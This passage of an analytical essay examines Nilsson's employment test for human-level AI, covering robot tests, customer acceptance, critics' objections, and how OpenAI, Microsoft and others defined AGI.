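Speed is a particular problem for language models. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had to stop for seconds at a time to plan its next movement. Some researchers told Williams that models like it might replace specialized robot software completely. Others doubted this, because Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on board a robot.

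Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test that comes close to Nilsson's idea of teaching a machine a job. Each model practiced a task five times with a simulated humanoid robot, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra played every melody on a toy piano, got every sum right on an abacus, and fitted every part onto a cart from a conveyor. However, none of the models got any laundry into the washing machine. A new restaurant dishwasher usually learns to load a rack on the first day, but in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got five dishes into the rack.

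### Whether physical work belongs in a test of intelligence

A mechanic who loses the use of her hands can no longer repair engines, but she is as intelligent as before. Similarly, a machine might understand small engines perfectly and fail at the repairer's job only because it lacks a good enough hand. Batteries are another physical limit. Rivière and Denain report that the best four-legged robots run for about two hours, while wheeled robots last much longer but struggle on rough or sloped ground. A robot roofer with a flawless mind might still have to come down several times a day to recharge, and it seems wrong for a test of intelligence to count that against it.

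Letting a person control a robot is one way to test whether its body is what keeps it from doing a job. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup, sends humanoid robots to clean people's homes for $30 an hour. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reports that a person at a central location operates each robot, with help from AI. If the operator can clean a home well using the robot's cameras and arms, that hardware is good enough, and the robot lacks something the operator supplies. The service is only weak evidence that the hardware is good enough, because it is a pilot for selected applicants and satisfied customers may be paying partly for the novelty.

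Figure's trials provide better evidence that the obstacle is often the AI model controlling the robot. A model that had first learned from the company's large collection of data on human behavior succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56 percent), while one that had not succeeded in only 9 percent, a difference that is unlikely to be luck. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (2026), in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家*, notes that both models used the same hardware and the same training data for the chores.

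*全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷* (新智元, 2026), another Chinese report, describes a simpler case from a simulated robot test. A language model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When the testers added a hint to hold the pot by its handles, the model lifted it steadily with both hands, which showed that the robot's hands were adequate for the task.

People who want to include physical jobs in the test can also argue that skilled movement is itself intelligent. Someone folding a towel has to predict how the cloth will fall, notice when it falls differently, and adjust the next movement. People find this easy, so they don't usually think of it as thinking. In an early post on how close AI was, the Foresight Institute described intelligence as a set of skills "from pouring coffee to doing integration by parts", plus the ability to recognize which skill a situation calls for.

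Roboticists disagree about which part of this is hardest. Williams describes a 2022 Google system in which a language model broke a chore into steps. The model might encode the fact that a placemat makes a poor rag, but other software had to pick the rag up, and producing the movements turned out to be the bigger bottleneck for many tasks. *π0.5* (2025), from the robot-model company Physical Intelligence, says the biggest challenge is instead doing even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects, and better motors alone would not solve either problem.

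Skilled movement by itself is still poor evidence of human-level intelligence. A squirrel moves through trees better than any robot, but it can't do a paralegal's work. The employment test avoids this problem because it requires paralegal work as well as physical work.

The test needs physical jobs only if skill at desk work doesn't reliably predict skill at controlling robots. Playground compared 21 language models and found that the better coders were usually better with robots too, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were much better with robots than their scores for coding and general ability predicted. Playground believes their makers trained them specifically for robot use. If so, controlling a robot is partly a separate ability, and a test made up entirely of desk jobs would have missed much of the improvement in it.

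On balance, the physical jobs belong in the test if the examiner first checks that the robot's hardware can do them. Nilsson's 1996 challenge limited the office robot to tasks its body could perform. An examiner could apply the same rule to the job list by having a skilled operator control the robot remotely to try each job. If the operator can't do a job either, the robot's failure is weak evidence about its intelligence.

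### When the customer wants a person

A machine marriage counselor might fail by doing its job badly, for example by forgetting which spouse had the affair. It might also fail because clients leave when they learn it is a machine, before it has said anything, and this kind of failure is much harder to score.

When people turn away a human worker, nobody takes that as proof that he can't do the job. Some women want only a woman to help them wash, and a male aide they turn away may be excellent. Nilsson's amendment suggests treating machines the same way, since it counts what they can do, not whether people adopt them. AI researchers in later surveys were told explicitly to ignore advantages that come simply from being human.

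"Acceptably performed" could also mean that the customer has to accept the performer. A store would read it this way, since a salesperson whom shoppers avoid sells nothing. But the score would then depend partly on shoppers' attitudes, and it would rise if they got used to machine salespeople, even if the machines didn't improve.

Brooks thought that for AI systems to succeed in our world, "we are going to have to like them". Ordinary competence is part of being likable. He complained that his bank's cash machine had asked him on every visit for thirty years whether he wanted to use Spanish, though he had never wanted to. A client who dismissed a care robot for repeating a question like this would be judging its work, so the examiner should count the dismissal as a failure.

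Clients' refusal to accept a machine is harder to separate from the machine's poor performance when the work depends on their cooperation. Diners' opinions of robots don't affect how clean a robot gets their plates, but a counselor can do little for a couple who won't talk openly. If they hold back because the counselor is a machine, the counseling is worse, even if the machine says exactly what a good human counselor would have said.

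An examiner could avoid this by hiding the machine, for instance by letting couples type to a counselor without telling them what it is. But the machine would have to lie if they asked whether it was married, which brings back the deception that Hayes and Ford disliked in the Turing test. Deceiving people in distress would also be hard to justify. A better trial would recruit couples willing to see either kind of counselor, assign them at random, tell them which kind they had, and compare how they were doing six months later. The examiner could report separately how many couples had refused to take part. The trial would then show whether the machine could do the job for couples willing to see it.

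The evidence on care robots supports only part of the claim that machines can do an aide's job. Salvador describes a 2025 review of 41 studies of robots for emotional support, communication, physical assistance and health management. The reviewers found benefits for depression and quality of life, but also concerns about usability and safety. A robot that cheers up a lonely person may still be unable to help her out of a chair. Salvador cautions that the findings do not establish that the humanoids now on the market can safely provide personal care.

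Some people who refuse a robot may object only to the person operating it. The robotics company 1X is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot whose owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar chores. As Salvador points out, buyers need to know when an operator connects and what the robot records. Someone who doesn't want a stranger looking around her bedroom through a camera might not mind a robot that worked alone.

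In a few jobs, the customer is partly paying for the worker to be human. Some visitors hire a tour guide to hear what it was like to grow up in the old town. A machine can't offer that, however well it knows the town's history, because it didn't grow up there, and this has nothing to do with its intelligence. An examiner could leave such services out of the score, but would have to be strict about which ones qualify. Otherwise a laboratory could excuse a machine that was bad with people by claiming that every unhappy customer had wanted a human.

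## Objections to measuring intelligence by paid work, and the replies

Some critics think paid work is the wrong thing to measure, however carefully the test is run. Ten years before Nilsson proposed his test, Hayes and Ford objected to using people as the standard at all. Later critics have objected to using jobs in particular.

### Airplanes and birds

For centuries, people who wanted to fly tried to build something like a bird. Hayes and Ford mention flying machines with beaks, a 1911 textbook on airplane design that still included flapping wings, and a US patent for a flying suit with feathers. Copying birds made sense when nobody knew how they stayed up, since the beak might have been important for stability. But progress was fast only after inventors stopped copying. The Wright brothers solved the problems of power, lift, stability and steering one at a time. Airplanes can now fly at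 three times the speed of sound, and nobody considers aviation a failure because they can't land on a branch or scoop a fish out of the sea.

Hayes and Ford wanted AI researchers to stop trying to copy people. They pointed out that there is "no shortage of humans" and that we already know how to make more. They preferred machines that would amplify human thinking as hydraulics amplify muscles, and they looked forward to owning several "useful idiot savants" for jobs like mowing the lawn and preparing taxes.

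Nilsson answered these objections in his history of the field. He agreed that programs already did some things better than people, but gave two reasons why researchers would keep trying to automate the rest of what people do. Employers would want AI systems that cost less than workers, however many workers there were, and scientists trying to understand the brain would keep building computer models of what it does.

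The economic reason answers the remark about supply well, since there was no shortage of people who could wash clothes by hand when washing machines went on sale. The scientific reason is weaker, because Hayes and Ford had already explained how a science can learn from machines that don't copy nature. Engineers discovered the airfoil by experimenting with artificial wings, and only then could anyone recognize one in a gull's wing.

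Both reasons show that people will pursue human-level AI, but not that it is a good goal. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson agrees that the economic pull is strong and thinks that this is the problem. He quotes Nilsson's 2005 article and argues against its aim. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had built machines 3,500 years ago that did all the work of his fellow Greeks, including herding sheep, making pots, repairing carts and bleeding the sick. The machines would have scored 100 percent on an employment test of the day. The Greeks would have had plenty of free time, but they would still have traveled by cart and treated disease by bloodletting. Most of the economic value created since then came from new goods and services, and Brynjolfsson expects the same of AI that helps people do new things.

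Brynjolfsson also worries that workers whom machines can replace will lose their bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the machines. Workers whom machines make more productive can still insist on a share of the gains. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) replies that this distinction between automating work and augmenting workers is vague, and that critics should question an economic system that concentrates the gains instead of blaming a test from 1950. The charge of vagueness seems fair. Brynjolfsson's main example of augmentation is Amazon, which reinvented the bookstore when it could have just installed robot cashiers, but clerks whose bookstores closed because of Amazon might not agree that it augmented them.

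Hayes and Ford have a strong case against human-level AI as the field's goal, and Brynjolfsson makes it stronger. Their case is much weaker against the employment test as a measure. The test doesn't require a machine to work the way a human does, so a machine can wash dishes by any method that gets them clean. Someone who thinks human-level AI would be a disaster also has at least as much reason to track progress toward it as someone trying to build it. But Nilsson's article proposed both the measure, which is the fraction of jobs machines can do, and the goal of having machines do those jobs. A laboratory that tries to raise its score is therefore pursuing the goal, whether or not it has thought about that.

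### Unpaid and hidden work

Casilli (2025), in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, criticizes the employment test by name for counting only work that is paid and recognized. Nilsson's list could include a nanny's job, for example, but not the same childcare done by the child's father.

Casilli is mainly concerned with the work that AI depends on. When website visitors pick out the objects in a picture to prove that they are human, their answers can help train image-recognition software, and nobody pays them. Other people label data or moderate posts for very little money. Casilli compares them to housewives, whose work economists and employers also long overlooked because it was unpaid and done at home.

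Nilsson can reasonably reply that he was using jobs as a sample of what people can do. In the passage that the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints, he wrote that jobs are "among" the things people can do. A sample can omit many tasks and still be good if those tasks don't require different abilities. Omitting housework is no problem, because Nilsson's 22 examples include a housekeeping cleaner, a dishwasher and a home health aide. Omitting picture labeling is no problem either, since a machine that can't recognize a bus will also fail as a tour guide. The size of the wage doesn't matter, because the fraction counts a dishwasher and a financial examiner equally.

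Raising a child is harder to cover with paid jobs. Nannies, teachers and nurses do most of the individual tasks for pay, but none of them is responsible for the same person for eighteen years, and that responsibility may well take abilities that no paid job tests. The simplest solution is to add parenthood to the list, and Nilsson's reasons for using paid jobs don't rule out including a few unpaid ones.

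Casilli's point about hidden workers is more serious, because it could make the score wrong. He argues that digital platforms make work look automated by concealing the people who do part of it. Hernández-Orallo describes the same thing, which some writers call "fauxtomation", in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*. A restaurant may seem to have automated its waiters when its customers are entering their own orders on their phones. A company could claim that its software does a receptionist's job while people in another country handle the difficult calls. Hernández-Orallo recommends that evaluations count all the resources behind a result, including human labor. An examiner running the employment test therefore has to find out who else was working during the trial.

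Casilli goes further and suggests that machines may never become fully independent, because they need a constant supply of data from people. This seems to confuse training with doing the job. A paralegal learned her work from teachers, textbooks and older colleagues, but she does it herself. A machine may need occasional retraining as laws and customs change, but so does she. An examiner should object only if the machine needs much more help than a human employee would get.

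One of Casilli's observations supports Nilsson's way of scoring. Casilli writes that every job has a conspicuous part and an inconspicuous part. A lawyer argues before a judge, but she also files evidence without much thought, and a short-order cook spends hours preparing ingredients before he rings the bell for a finished dish. He complains that studies of automation count an occupation as replaceable when software can do enough of its visible tasks. Nilsson's test avoids this mistake because a machine has to do the whole job, so one that argued brilliantly in court but never filed the evidence would fail as a lawyer.

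### When machines change the work

Word processors put most typists out of work without being able to feed paper into a typewriter or change a ribbon. Davis, in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, uses this example to argue that matching human abilities may be "entirely irrelevant" to whether a machine replaces workers. Employers compared typists by speed and errors per page, but neither measure is useful for comparing word processors. Typists could also do things that word processors couldn't, such as telling a boss that his letter was bad. Most lost their jobs anyway, because their bosses could now type and correct letters themselves.

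Hernández-Orallo expects AI to have similar effects, and distinguishes displacement from replacement. An employee who used to look after a handful of clients may now work with software that deals with thousands. She sets its targets, checks its decisions and prepares material to train it. Her old post no longer exists, but the software hasn't taken it over, and she now does tasks that nobody did before. Sometimes employers need more people after such a change. Brynjolfsson notes that jet engines made each pilot far more productive, and that airlines then hired more pilots because many more people wanted to fly.

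Davis is right that the employment test is a poor way to predict who will lose their jobs. In the 1980s, a word processor would have failed a trial as a typist, since it couldn't read bad handwriting or ask what an unclear sentence meant. The score would have stayed the same while typists across the country lost their jobs. But the score would have been correct for a test of intelligence, because word processors weren't intelligent. Nilsson's amendment, which counts capability and ignores adoption, protects the test from most of this objection.

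One objection to the employment test is that an examiner must decide what counts as doing a job. If she judges only by the main result, a washing machine does a laundress's job, and household appliances count toward the score. If she judges by the worker's exact activities, a machine could fail as a typist because it can't change a ribbon. A sensible compromise is to put the machine in an ordinary workplace, make no changes to accommodate it, and let the boss ask for anything he would ask of a typist. A word processor would fail because it couldn't tell him whether his letter was too rude.

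This compromise gets more artificial as time passes. Employers won't keep typing pools open for testing machines, so an examiner with a list from 2005 will eventually have to recreate jobs that no longer exist. An old list also omits new occupations. Brynjolfsson reports that 60 percent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940, so a machine that could do every job on a 1940 list might still be unable to do most of today's work. Keeping the old list stops vanished jobs from distorting the score, but examiners still have to add new jobs, and the score will fall whenever machines can't do them yet.

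### Jobs that suit people

A machine could be extremely useful in hundreds of occupations and still score zero on a test that requires it to do every task in a job. A radiologist, for example, reads scans and comforts frightened patients because one person can learn to do both. According to Brynjolfsson, the US government's list of occupations gives radiologists 26 tasks besides reading mammograms. He thought in 2022 that AI might already read mammograms better than radiologists but could not do the other tasks. He and two colleagues had earlier looked at 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. Their finding illustrates the problem, but it predates current language models, so it is weak evidence of what machines can do now.

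Critics think the employment test would be unfair to machines. People who are good at one mental task tend to be fairly good at others, and employers have built jobs around the combinations of abilities that people have. Machines have different combinations. Brynjolfsson points out that a pocket calculator from the 1970s multiplies better than any human, and that a chimpanzee has better short-term memory. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, thinks that an AI able to match people in every area would already be vastly superhuman in some of them, so he prefers the term "human-capable" to "human-level". *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (2025) lists a number of tests for AI, including one based on economically valuable work, and observes that many of them treat human intelligence as an upper bound.

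Mathematics is a good test case for this objection. A machine might prove a famous conjecture that mathematicians have worked on for more than a century, but be unable to do most of the other jobs on Nilsson's list.

Suppose Nilsson's list of 1,500 jobs has one entry for mathematicians. Doing that job would raise a machine's score by less than a tenth of a percentage point, the same as packing boxes would. Mathematicians also teach, supervise students, review each other's papers and decide which problems are worth working on, so an examiner who required the whole job might give no credit to a machine that could do only part of it.

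A defender of the test could reply that people have overrated a single accomplishment before, as they did with chess. But the comparison with chess is much less convincing if the machine is a general-purpose language model that can also write software and control a robot.

An AI that proved a major mathematical conjecture might still be unable to load a washing machine, like every language model in Artificial Analysis's robot test. A human who proved the conjecture would be one of the best mathematicians in the world even if she had never done laundry, and she could learn to load a washing machine in about five minutes.

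The objection is correct that the score leaves out how far machines exceed people at any kind of work. It measures only the fraction of kinds of human work that machines can do. It would be badly wrong to read a score of 10 percent as meaning that machines are a tenth as intelligent as a person, or that they are still weak. Nilsson's question was whether machines can do what humans do, and the score does measure that. A machine that proves famous conjectures but fails at most of the jobs on the list can't do what humans do.

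Davis and Hernández-Orallo would prefer a more detailed assessment to a single score. Davis advises testers to look for strengths and weaknesses instead of giving a mark out of 100. He notes that tests for humans never check the abilities that all humans share. A program of the 2010s might answer an exam question about what happens to the particles in melting iron but fail to say whether you can fold a watermelon. Current models can answer the watermelon question, but his general point still applies to exams. It applies less to a long trial in a real job, which will sooner or later test those shared abilities.

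Hernández-Orallo recommends testing abilities, since success at one task is weak evidence of success at another. For example, computers reached superhuman level at chess in the late 1990s but needed about twenty more years for Go. He describes a list of fourteen abilities, including navigation, planning, understanding other minds and knowing one's own limits. The list treats two abilities as separate if a system could conceivably master one and fail at the other. Scoring a model on each ability would show, for instance, that it was excellent at reasoning and terrible at handling objects. However, researchers chose the fourteen abilities, so the list lacks the main advantage of a list of jobs, which comes from outside the field. It would be better to publish the ability scores alongside the fraction of jobs machines can do, to explain why machines fail at the rest.

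### A warning that comes too late

If a government waited for machines to pass the employment test before preparing for human-level AI, machines could already do every job on the list when it started. By then, if Goertzel is right about uneven abilities, they would be far beyond people in many areas. Workers would also have very little bargaining power. Brynjolfsson accepts that a fully automated economy could share its wealth widely, but he points out that people whose work nobody needed would be in a weak position if those in control later decided to share less. Workers would have to secure their share while employers still needed them.

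The most important change might come earlier still, for a reason that I. J. Good gave in 1965 and Nilsson quotes. Good imagined a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of these activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". His argument also holds for a machine that surpasses people only at designing machines. Such a machine could start improving itself while it still couldn't do most of the jobs on the list, such as cleaning hotel rooms.

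One reply is that the test can give warning before the score reaches 100 percent. Nilsson proposed measuring the fraction of listed jobs that machines can do, so a rise from 5 percent to 15 percent in three years would be a clear warning while machines still couldn't do 85 percent of them. He expected some of the consequences to emerge gradually, as machines took over more jobs and the people who had done them looked for others. Because he counted what machines could do, the score should also start to rise before employers adopt them, which would give workers and governments some time to prepare.

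This reply works better for job loss than for Good's scenario. Every job adds the same amount to the fraction, so a rise of one percentage point could mean that machines have learned 15 kinds of packing and assembly, or 15 kinds of engineering and research. The list of passed jobs shows which. For anyone worried about an intelligence explosion, the entry for computer programmers matters much more than the total.

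Measuring the fraction may also take so long that the result comes too late. A year-long trial of each job is the best protection against machines that rely on prepared routines, but AI changes quickly. Goertzel warned in 2023 that any ability he described had probably improved by the time people read about it. A model might be obsolete before its year-long trial ended. Shorter trials would give earlier but less reliable warnings. For jobs such as programming and AI research, where a late result could matter most, it would make sense to run short trials every few months and accept some false alarms.

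## From a research goal to company definitions of AGI

Nilsson proposed the employment test to measure progress, but most of the people who took it up used it to define what they were trying to build, which they usually called artificial general intelligence. Goertzel popularized that term as the title of a book he edited, which he dates to 2005, the year of Nilsson's article. He concedes that the term still has no precise definition that most researchers accept.

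Unlike a measure, a definition needs a threshold. Nilsson had been vague about his, writing "most" jobs in one place and defending "all" in another. This mattered little while he was only counting the jobs machines could do, but mattered more once companies wrote a similar definition into contracts.

### A destination for the roadmap

In October 2009 a group of AGI researchers met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to draw up a roadmap for their field. They soon found that they agreed on neither a starting point nor a destination. Adams and colleagues, who published the results in 2012, chose Nilsson's statement as the destination and called it a "pragmatic, high-level goal".

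They would have welcomed something more exact, and they encouraged other researchers to develop precise measures of particular abilities. But they thought human intelligence was too varied for a comprehensive, fine-grained measure. Two people who are equally able overall can differ widely in what they are good at, and psychologists had long disagreed about how many kinds of intelligence there are. The workshop's members also disagreed about how to build AGI, but they could agree that a machine able to learn any of thousands of paid jobs would qualify. They thought the field's biggest obstacle, apart from the technical problems, was the lack of a common framework for comparing results, so they valued agreement on a rough goal more than precision.

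They then drew a map of the route, based on how children develop. One axis followed the stages described by the psychologist Jean Piaget, from a baby learning to grasp things to an adolescent reasoning about hypothetical cases. The other followed Lev Vygotsky, who emphasized what children learn from other people and from their culture's tools, such as books and calculators. Adams and colleagues wrote Nilsson's name at the far corner, where both kinds of development are complete.

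They placed a series of trials between birth and that corner. In one, a system would have to learn video games its developers had never seen, using only the picture, sound and score. In another, it would join a real high school class as a character on a big screen. Hidden staff could handle speech recognition if necessary, and examiners could survey the other students about how it behaved.

Adams and colleagues also included the coffee test on the map and worked out its rules in some detail. The robot has to knock on a stranger's door, explain itself, find the kitchen, make coffee the way the householder likes it, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. They estimated that a ten-year-old could do this in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice.

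To track progress, they proposed linking the tasks in each trial to fourteen areas of competence, such as perception, planning and social interaction. A system's builders could claim very substantial progress if it did well in half of these areas across several trials, and could claim to have almost reached the goal if it did well in 90 percent.

The roadmap defined its goal by Nilsson's percentage of jobs but measured progress by the percentage of competence areas. A system that did well in thirteen of the fourteen areas would score 93 percent, but if the missing area were memory, it probably couldn't keep any job on Nilsson's list. Adams and colleagues acknowledged that their roadmap gave no precise measure of progress. They wanted it mainly to get researchers with different approaches working on the same problems, and a shared goal may have been enough for that.

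### An exam for every job

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, wanted a definition he could use in arguments with people who said that AGI was too ill-defined to discuss. He listed four candidates in what he thought was increasing order of difficulty: a demanding version of the Turing test, the coffee test, a robot that enrolls at a university and earns a degree, and the employment test. He leaned toward the employment test, though he expected to choose a new definition sometime in the next twenty years.

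He also suggested running the test by drawing up a fixed list of economically important jobs, preparing a vocational exam for each, and scoring machines on the exams. Doing a job "acceptably", in Nilsson's wording, would then mean passing its exam, and nobody would need to find 1,500 employers willing to try a machine.

Muehlhauser's example was the American commercial driver's license, which truck drivers need. Applicants take a written test on the rules and then a practical one, in which they inspect the truck and explain what they are checking, back it up within marked lines, and drive it on public roads. A language model could probably pass the written part easily. The practical part is a much better test because passing it requires handling a truck as well as knowing about trucks. The examiner also has no stake in how well AI does.

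But a license only allows a driver to start work. Truckers also tie down loads, put on snow chains, notice when the paperwork belongs to a different trailer, and persuade warehouse clerks to unload them sooner. The license exam can leave out most of these tasks because nearly any person who passes it can learn them on the job. An examiner has no reason to assume this of a machine. A driving system might back up a trailer perfectly and still not know what to do when the warehouse gate is locked.

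This problem has already arisen with university exams. A May 2024 version of Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* noted that language models could pass degree-level exams without attending classes. Passing such an exam is decent evidence that a human student can do a range of other things, but the models of 2024 could pass one and still be unable to hold most of the jobs that graduates get. This result also contradicted Muehlhauser's order of difficulty, since machines were passing university exams before any robot could reliably make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

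Publishing the exams would create another problem. *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that developers end up tuning their models to published test sets, at least indirectly. The article instead proposes a test of useful work in which the judge can design any experience and does not reveal it to the AI beforehand. But two judges may set work of very different difficulty, which makes their results harder to compare than scores on a standard exam.

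Muehlhauser suspected that no single person could pass all the exams. If so, that matters little for measuring progress, but it is a problem for defining human-level AI. Even an extraordinary person who qualified in twenty trades over a lifetime would score only 1.3 percent on a list of 1,500. A perfect score represents the abilities of a whole country's workforce, so a machine could be far more capable than any individual and still fall well short. An examiner could bring the standard closer to what one person can do by picking a few jobs at random and checking whether the machine qualifies in about the time a human beginner takes.

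### How the test shrank to one job

Many people have probably met a version of the employment test that is very different from Nilsson's. Wikipedia's 2024 article described a machine that does "an economically important job at least as well as humans" in the same job. As evidence of progress, it mentioned that AI was replacing people in roles as varied as fast food and marketing. *Artificial general intelligence* (2026), a copy of an encyclopedia-style article on the blog A Medley of Potpourri, still had the one-job wording in February 2026.

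The change may have happened when the quotation was shortened. Muehlhauser quoted Nilsson with several words cut and others added in brackets, and his version ends with "economically important jobs". Wikipedia's list also includes the coffee test and the university test, which Muehlhauser discussed alongside Nilsson's. Someone working from his article would only have had to change "jobs" to "job" to get Wikipedia's wording.

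That makes the test much easier. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations by hand for observatories, engineers and others. By the early 1950s, electronic machines did these calculations far faster and with fewer mistakes. Under the one-job version, machines had arguably reached human-level AI before the Dartmouth workshop gave the field its name, though they would have scored less than a tenth of a percent on a list of 1,500 jobs.

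The one-job test also lets a laboratory choose the job, and it will naturally choose an easy one. Nilsson took his list from a labor agency, which prevented this. The one-job test is stricter in one respect, since the machine has to work at least as well as people do, not just acceptably. But this hardly makes up for dropping 1,499 jobs.

A test with only one economic task can still be useful if its author claims less for it. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Mustafa Suleyman (2023), a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The AI would have to research and design a product, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. People would only approve certain steps, open the bank account and sign documents.

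This task is much broader than most single jobs, though luck would affect the result, as it does for human shopkeepers. Suleyman wanted to know what a machine could achieve, not whether it was intelligent. He called a system that passed "artificial capable intelligence", a stage between the AI of 2023 and AGI.

### OpenAI's definition

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is probably the best-known definition of AGI based on work. It resembles Nilsson's but differs in important ways.

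| | Nilsson, 2005 | OpenAI, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| How much work | A fraction of listed jobs; "most" or all for human-level AI | "Most", with no list |
| How well | Acceptably | Better than humans |
| How autonomously | Enough to automate the job | "Highly autonomous" |
| Physical work | Included by name | Not mentioned |

OpenAI did not specify what "most" applies to. Suppose an economy employs sixty cleaners at $30,000 a year and forty engineers at $120,000. The engineers are 40 percent of the workers but earn 73 percent of the wages. A machine that outperformed all of the engineers but couldn't clean would do most of the work by value, but less than half by headcount. Nilsson's fraction would be 50 percent, because the machine could do one of the two occupations.

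The value of work also changes once machines can do it. People once earned salaries doing arithmetic by hand, and now it is almost free. If other work loses its market value too, the valuable work at any given time will tend to be whatever machines still do badly. Machines could then improve for decades without outperforming people at most valuable work. Nilsson had a similar problem with the whip-makers, which an examiner can solve by keeping an old list of jobs. To do the same, OpenAI would have to choose a date and value all work at that date's wages.

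OpenAI set a higher standard for quality than Nilsson did. Many law firms would welcome a machine that did a paralegal's work slightly worse than a good paralegal, at a fiftieth of the cost. Its work might well be acceptable in Nilsson's sense, but it would not outperform the good paralegal. OpenAI also did not specify which humans a machine has to outperform, and the average paralegal is much easier to beat than the best one.

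Autonomy is harder to compare. Nilsson did not require it separately, but a machine that needs a person beside it all day has not automated a job. Still, few employees are highly autonomous. A hand packer has a supervisor, and a senior colleague checks a new paralegal's documents. Nilsson could count a machine that needed as much supervision as these workers do, while OpenAI's wording suggests more independence than many employers allow their staff.

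A machine that can't do physical work is the most likely to satisfy one definition and fail the other. OpenAI's definition covers cleaning and packing in principle, because they are economically valuable. But if desk work makes up more than half of all economically valuable work, a machine without hands could be AGI by that definition and still fail at most of Nilsson's sample jobs. Suleyman thought that most of the world's economic output passes "in some way" through screens that an AI could use. This is probably true, but some of that output still depends on physical work, such as growing the wheat that a farmer sells through a website.

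In *Position* (2023), researchers at Google DeepMind avoided this ambiguity by describing AGI as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, with no reference to economic value. They also divided AGI into levels. To reach the level they call competent, a system has to outperform half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, which draws on their survey of earlier definitions, lists economically valuable work and human-level performance on cognitive tasks as separate kinds of definition.

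OpenAI's charter does not mention Nilsson or give any other source for its definition. The definition closely resembles his phrase about "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay", but the resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because anyone who wanted a practical definition of AGI might have thought of paid work, as Simon had in 1965.

OpenAI has not always kept to its own definition. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, a page about its mission, describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". A machine could be smarter than most people and still be bad at most jobs because it has no hands or can't remember last week's instructions. The difference is harmless in a mission statement, but OpenAI's agreements with its largest investor needed a firmer definition.

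### What the definition was worth to Microsoft

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and much more later. In return it received rights to OpenAI's technology, but only to technology short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a financial reason to dispute it. If they had gone to court, a judge might have had to rule on what "most economically valuable work" means.

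The two companies seem to have recognized the problem. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that they had agreed in 2023 on a financial threshold, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

Profits are a poor measure of intelligence, although they are much easier to check than intelligence itself. A company with a popular narrow product and few competitors can make $100 billion. A company that built a machine able to do every job on Nilsson's list might make very little if five rivals had equally good machines. Suleyman's $1 million test has a milder form of the same defect, because he specified what the machine had to do to earn the money.

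In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify it. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so. However, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and would include models built after AGI. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI by itself.

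The panel was better than having a board judge its own company's claim. But the companies did not explain in their announcement how the experts would test a system, and the experts would have faced all the problems Nilsson left open, including which jobs to count and how well a machine must do them. They could have started with a fixed list of jobs and an exam for each.

In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement so that they largely no longer needed to decide whether AGI had been reached. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 regardless of its technological progress, up to a total cap. The revised deal also leaves Microsoft free to compete directly with OpenAI, according to Sweezy (2026) in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. By July, Microsoft had given up its exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products, according to Malik (2026)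 in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*.

Two companies with skilled lawyers and billions of dollars at stake tried a definition based on work, then one based on profits, then a panel of experts, and ended up relying mostly on dates. Their experience suggests that a definition of AGI without a list or a procedure is very hard to enforce, though it doesn't show that the idea of AGI is meaningless.

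OpenAI's leaders have become more relaxed about the term AGI. In December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AGI had gone "whooshing by" with less effect on society than people expected. He was almost certainly not using the charter's definition, because employers would have made use of machines that could outperform their staff at most of their work. When OpenAI published new principles in April 2026, heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) noted that they put less emphasis on AGI than the charter had. However, OpenAI's *Our principles* still anticipates working with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems.

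### Abilities instead of jobs

Goertzel classes Nilsson's view as the pragmatic approach to general intelligence because it focuses on the useful things people can do. A psychological approach, by contrast, looks for the underlying abilities that make those things possible. Goertzel thinks the choice between them makes a large difference. In 2023 he argued that language models were not a viable route to human-level AGI, but he also thought that a somewhat improved one, with the right interfaces and a body, might come quite close to meeting Nilsson's criterion.

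The most developed psychological definition so far is in *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and more than thirty colleagues published in October 2025. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists built from decades of data on how people's test scores correlate.

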